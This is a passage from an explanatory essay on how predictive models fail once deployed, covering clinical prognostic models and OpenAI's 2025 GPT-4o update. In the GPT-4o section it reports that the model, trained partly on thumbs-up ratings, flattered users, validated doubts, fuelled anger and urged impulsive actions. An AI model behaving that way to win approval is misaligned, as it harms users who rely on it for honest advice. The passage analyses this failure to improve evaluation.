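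Calibration, which compares predicted with actual rates, would detect a change in both examples. Among patients with a 40% forecast, the actual rate is now 20%. A lower rate is harmful when the outcome is survival but beneficial when it is a heart attack, so the size of the error doesn't show whether the policy helps. In this simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if the new policy changed nothing that matters. Refitting the cancer model wouldn't help, since it would then predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours and make withholding radiotherapy look even more sensible.

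The cancer centre had treated everyone, so its own records could not have revealed the missing arrow. It would have needed trials, records from elsewhere or existing medical knowledge of how these tumours respond. Since deployment, nobody with a fast-growing tumour receives radiotherapy, so the centre's new records can't show how such patients would fare with it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* makes a similar point about ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. If a hospital denies ECMO to patients with a poor forecast, it won't notice when better technology would have saved them.

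*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. Such records would help, but doctors may make exceptions for patients who seem stronger than their score implies, which would exaggerate the benefit of treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers give randomly chosen doctors or other caregivers access to the model, then compare outcomes for all patients of caregivers with and without access.

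### Thumbs-up as a reward

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The update used ratings from users as one of its rewards in training. A plausible graph is

helpfulness → thumbs-up ← agreeableness

agreeableness → the user's longer-term interests (often harmful)

A thumbs-up is an effect of helpfulness, but people also give one to an answer that agrees with them.

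According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

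A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose making an answer more agreeable lowers the primary reward by 1 and raises the thumbs-up reward by 3. If thumbs-up ratings have a weight of 0.2, the total changes by −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, and training discourages flattery. At a weight of 0.5 the total changes by +0.5, and training encourages it. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI published no weights.)

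Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in a randomised comparison, and they seemed to like it. But the comparison measured ratings, preferences and usage, which a model can raise by being more agreeable as well as by being more useful. Like a drug trial that records only a surrogate outcome, it showed that the update increased approval, but not that the update served users better.

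OpenAI knew about the arrow from agreeableness to approval, since its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process had no test for it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the test results were good. A sycophancy test on the new model could have revealed the problem before release. Comparing the ratings of agreeable and less agreeable versions of the same answer might also have revealed it.

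The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company also says the episode made it recognise how many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction might be a better label, but people can also stay satisfied with flattery for a long time.

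### Bad labels and broken proxies

The health score failed because its label was badly chosen. Nobody was trying to raise patients' costs, and the racial gap was already in the records. An analyst could find the gap by measuring illness directly, without intervening, and could remove most of it by choosing another label.

The pneumonia and cancer models predicted outcomes that people do care about, death and survival. Their forecasts were accurate under the old treatment policy but would become wrong if a hospital used them to change the treatment. Choosing another label from the records would not fix this, because the records show only what did happen to each patient, and the hospital needs to estimate what would happen under each treatment.

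GPT-4o's training seems to have combined a flawed label with too much optimisation for it. Users' ratings probably favoured agreeable answers even before anyone trained on them. The ratings were still informative, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The harm came from optimising for them so strongly that agreeableness outweighed the other signals.

Comparing the label with a better measure of the target on a sample of cases can reveal a fault that would exist even if nobody acted on the score. If the fault arises only when someone acts on the score, the evidence has to come from an intervention or from knowledge of the causal graph.

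### How much the cases can support

Case reports can't show how often predictors fail, because researchers have little reason to write about a predictor that works. Suppose 50 of 1,000 predictors do harm, and researchers write up half of those but only 1% of the others. About 70% of the reports would then describe harm, even though only 5% of the predictors cause it. Case reports also depend on access to the system. Obermeyer and colleagues note that large-scale algorithms are usually proprietary, and they could explain the racial gap only because they had the score's inputs, its label and the patients' later outcomes. For GPT-4o, the public has mainly OpenAI's own account, which the company calls an early assessment.

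Analysts also usually draw the graph after they know what went wrong. The arrow from agreeableness to approval looks obvious now, but before the release some of OpenAI's testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Someone drawing the graph then might have left the arrow out.

Several causal graphs can fit the same case, even in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that removes one change at a time, so the ratings may have caused most of the flattery or only some of it. Lower spending on Black patients could come from poverty, which makes it harder to reach a doctor, or from how doctors and patients interact. Both explanations support changing the label, but a health system that also wants to close the spending gap would need to know which matters more.

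A graph drawn before deployment is better evidence than one drawn afterwards, because events can contradict it. The work on the health score came closest to providing such evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues proposed that a new label would shrink the racial gap, and it did in the manufacturer's records. But this tested only how patients were ranked, not how their health changed. The researchers on the pneumonia project predicted harm and rightly did not test that prediction on patients.

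For a fuller test in the cancer example, the centre could record its graph's predictions before a cluster trial. The graph predicts that using the model will lower survival among patients with fast-growing tumours and leave it unchanged among the rest. The trial would not show whether radiotherapy also helps patients with slow-growing tumours, because those patients receive it in both arms.
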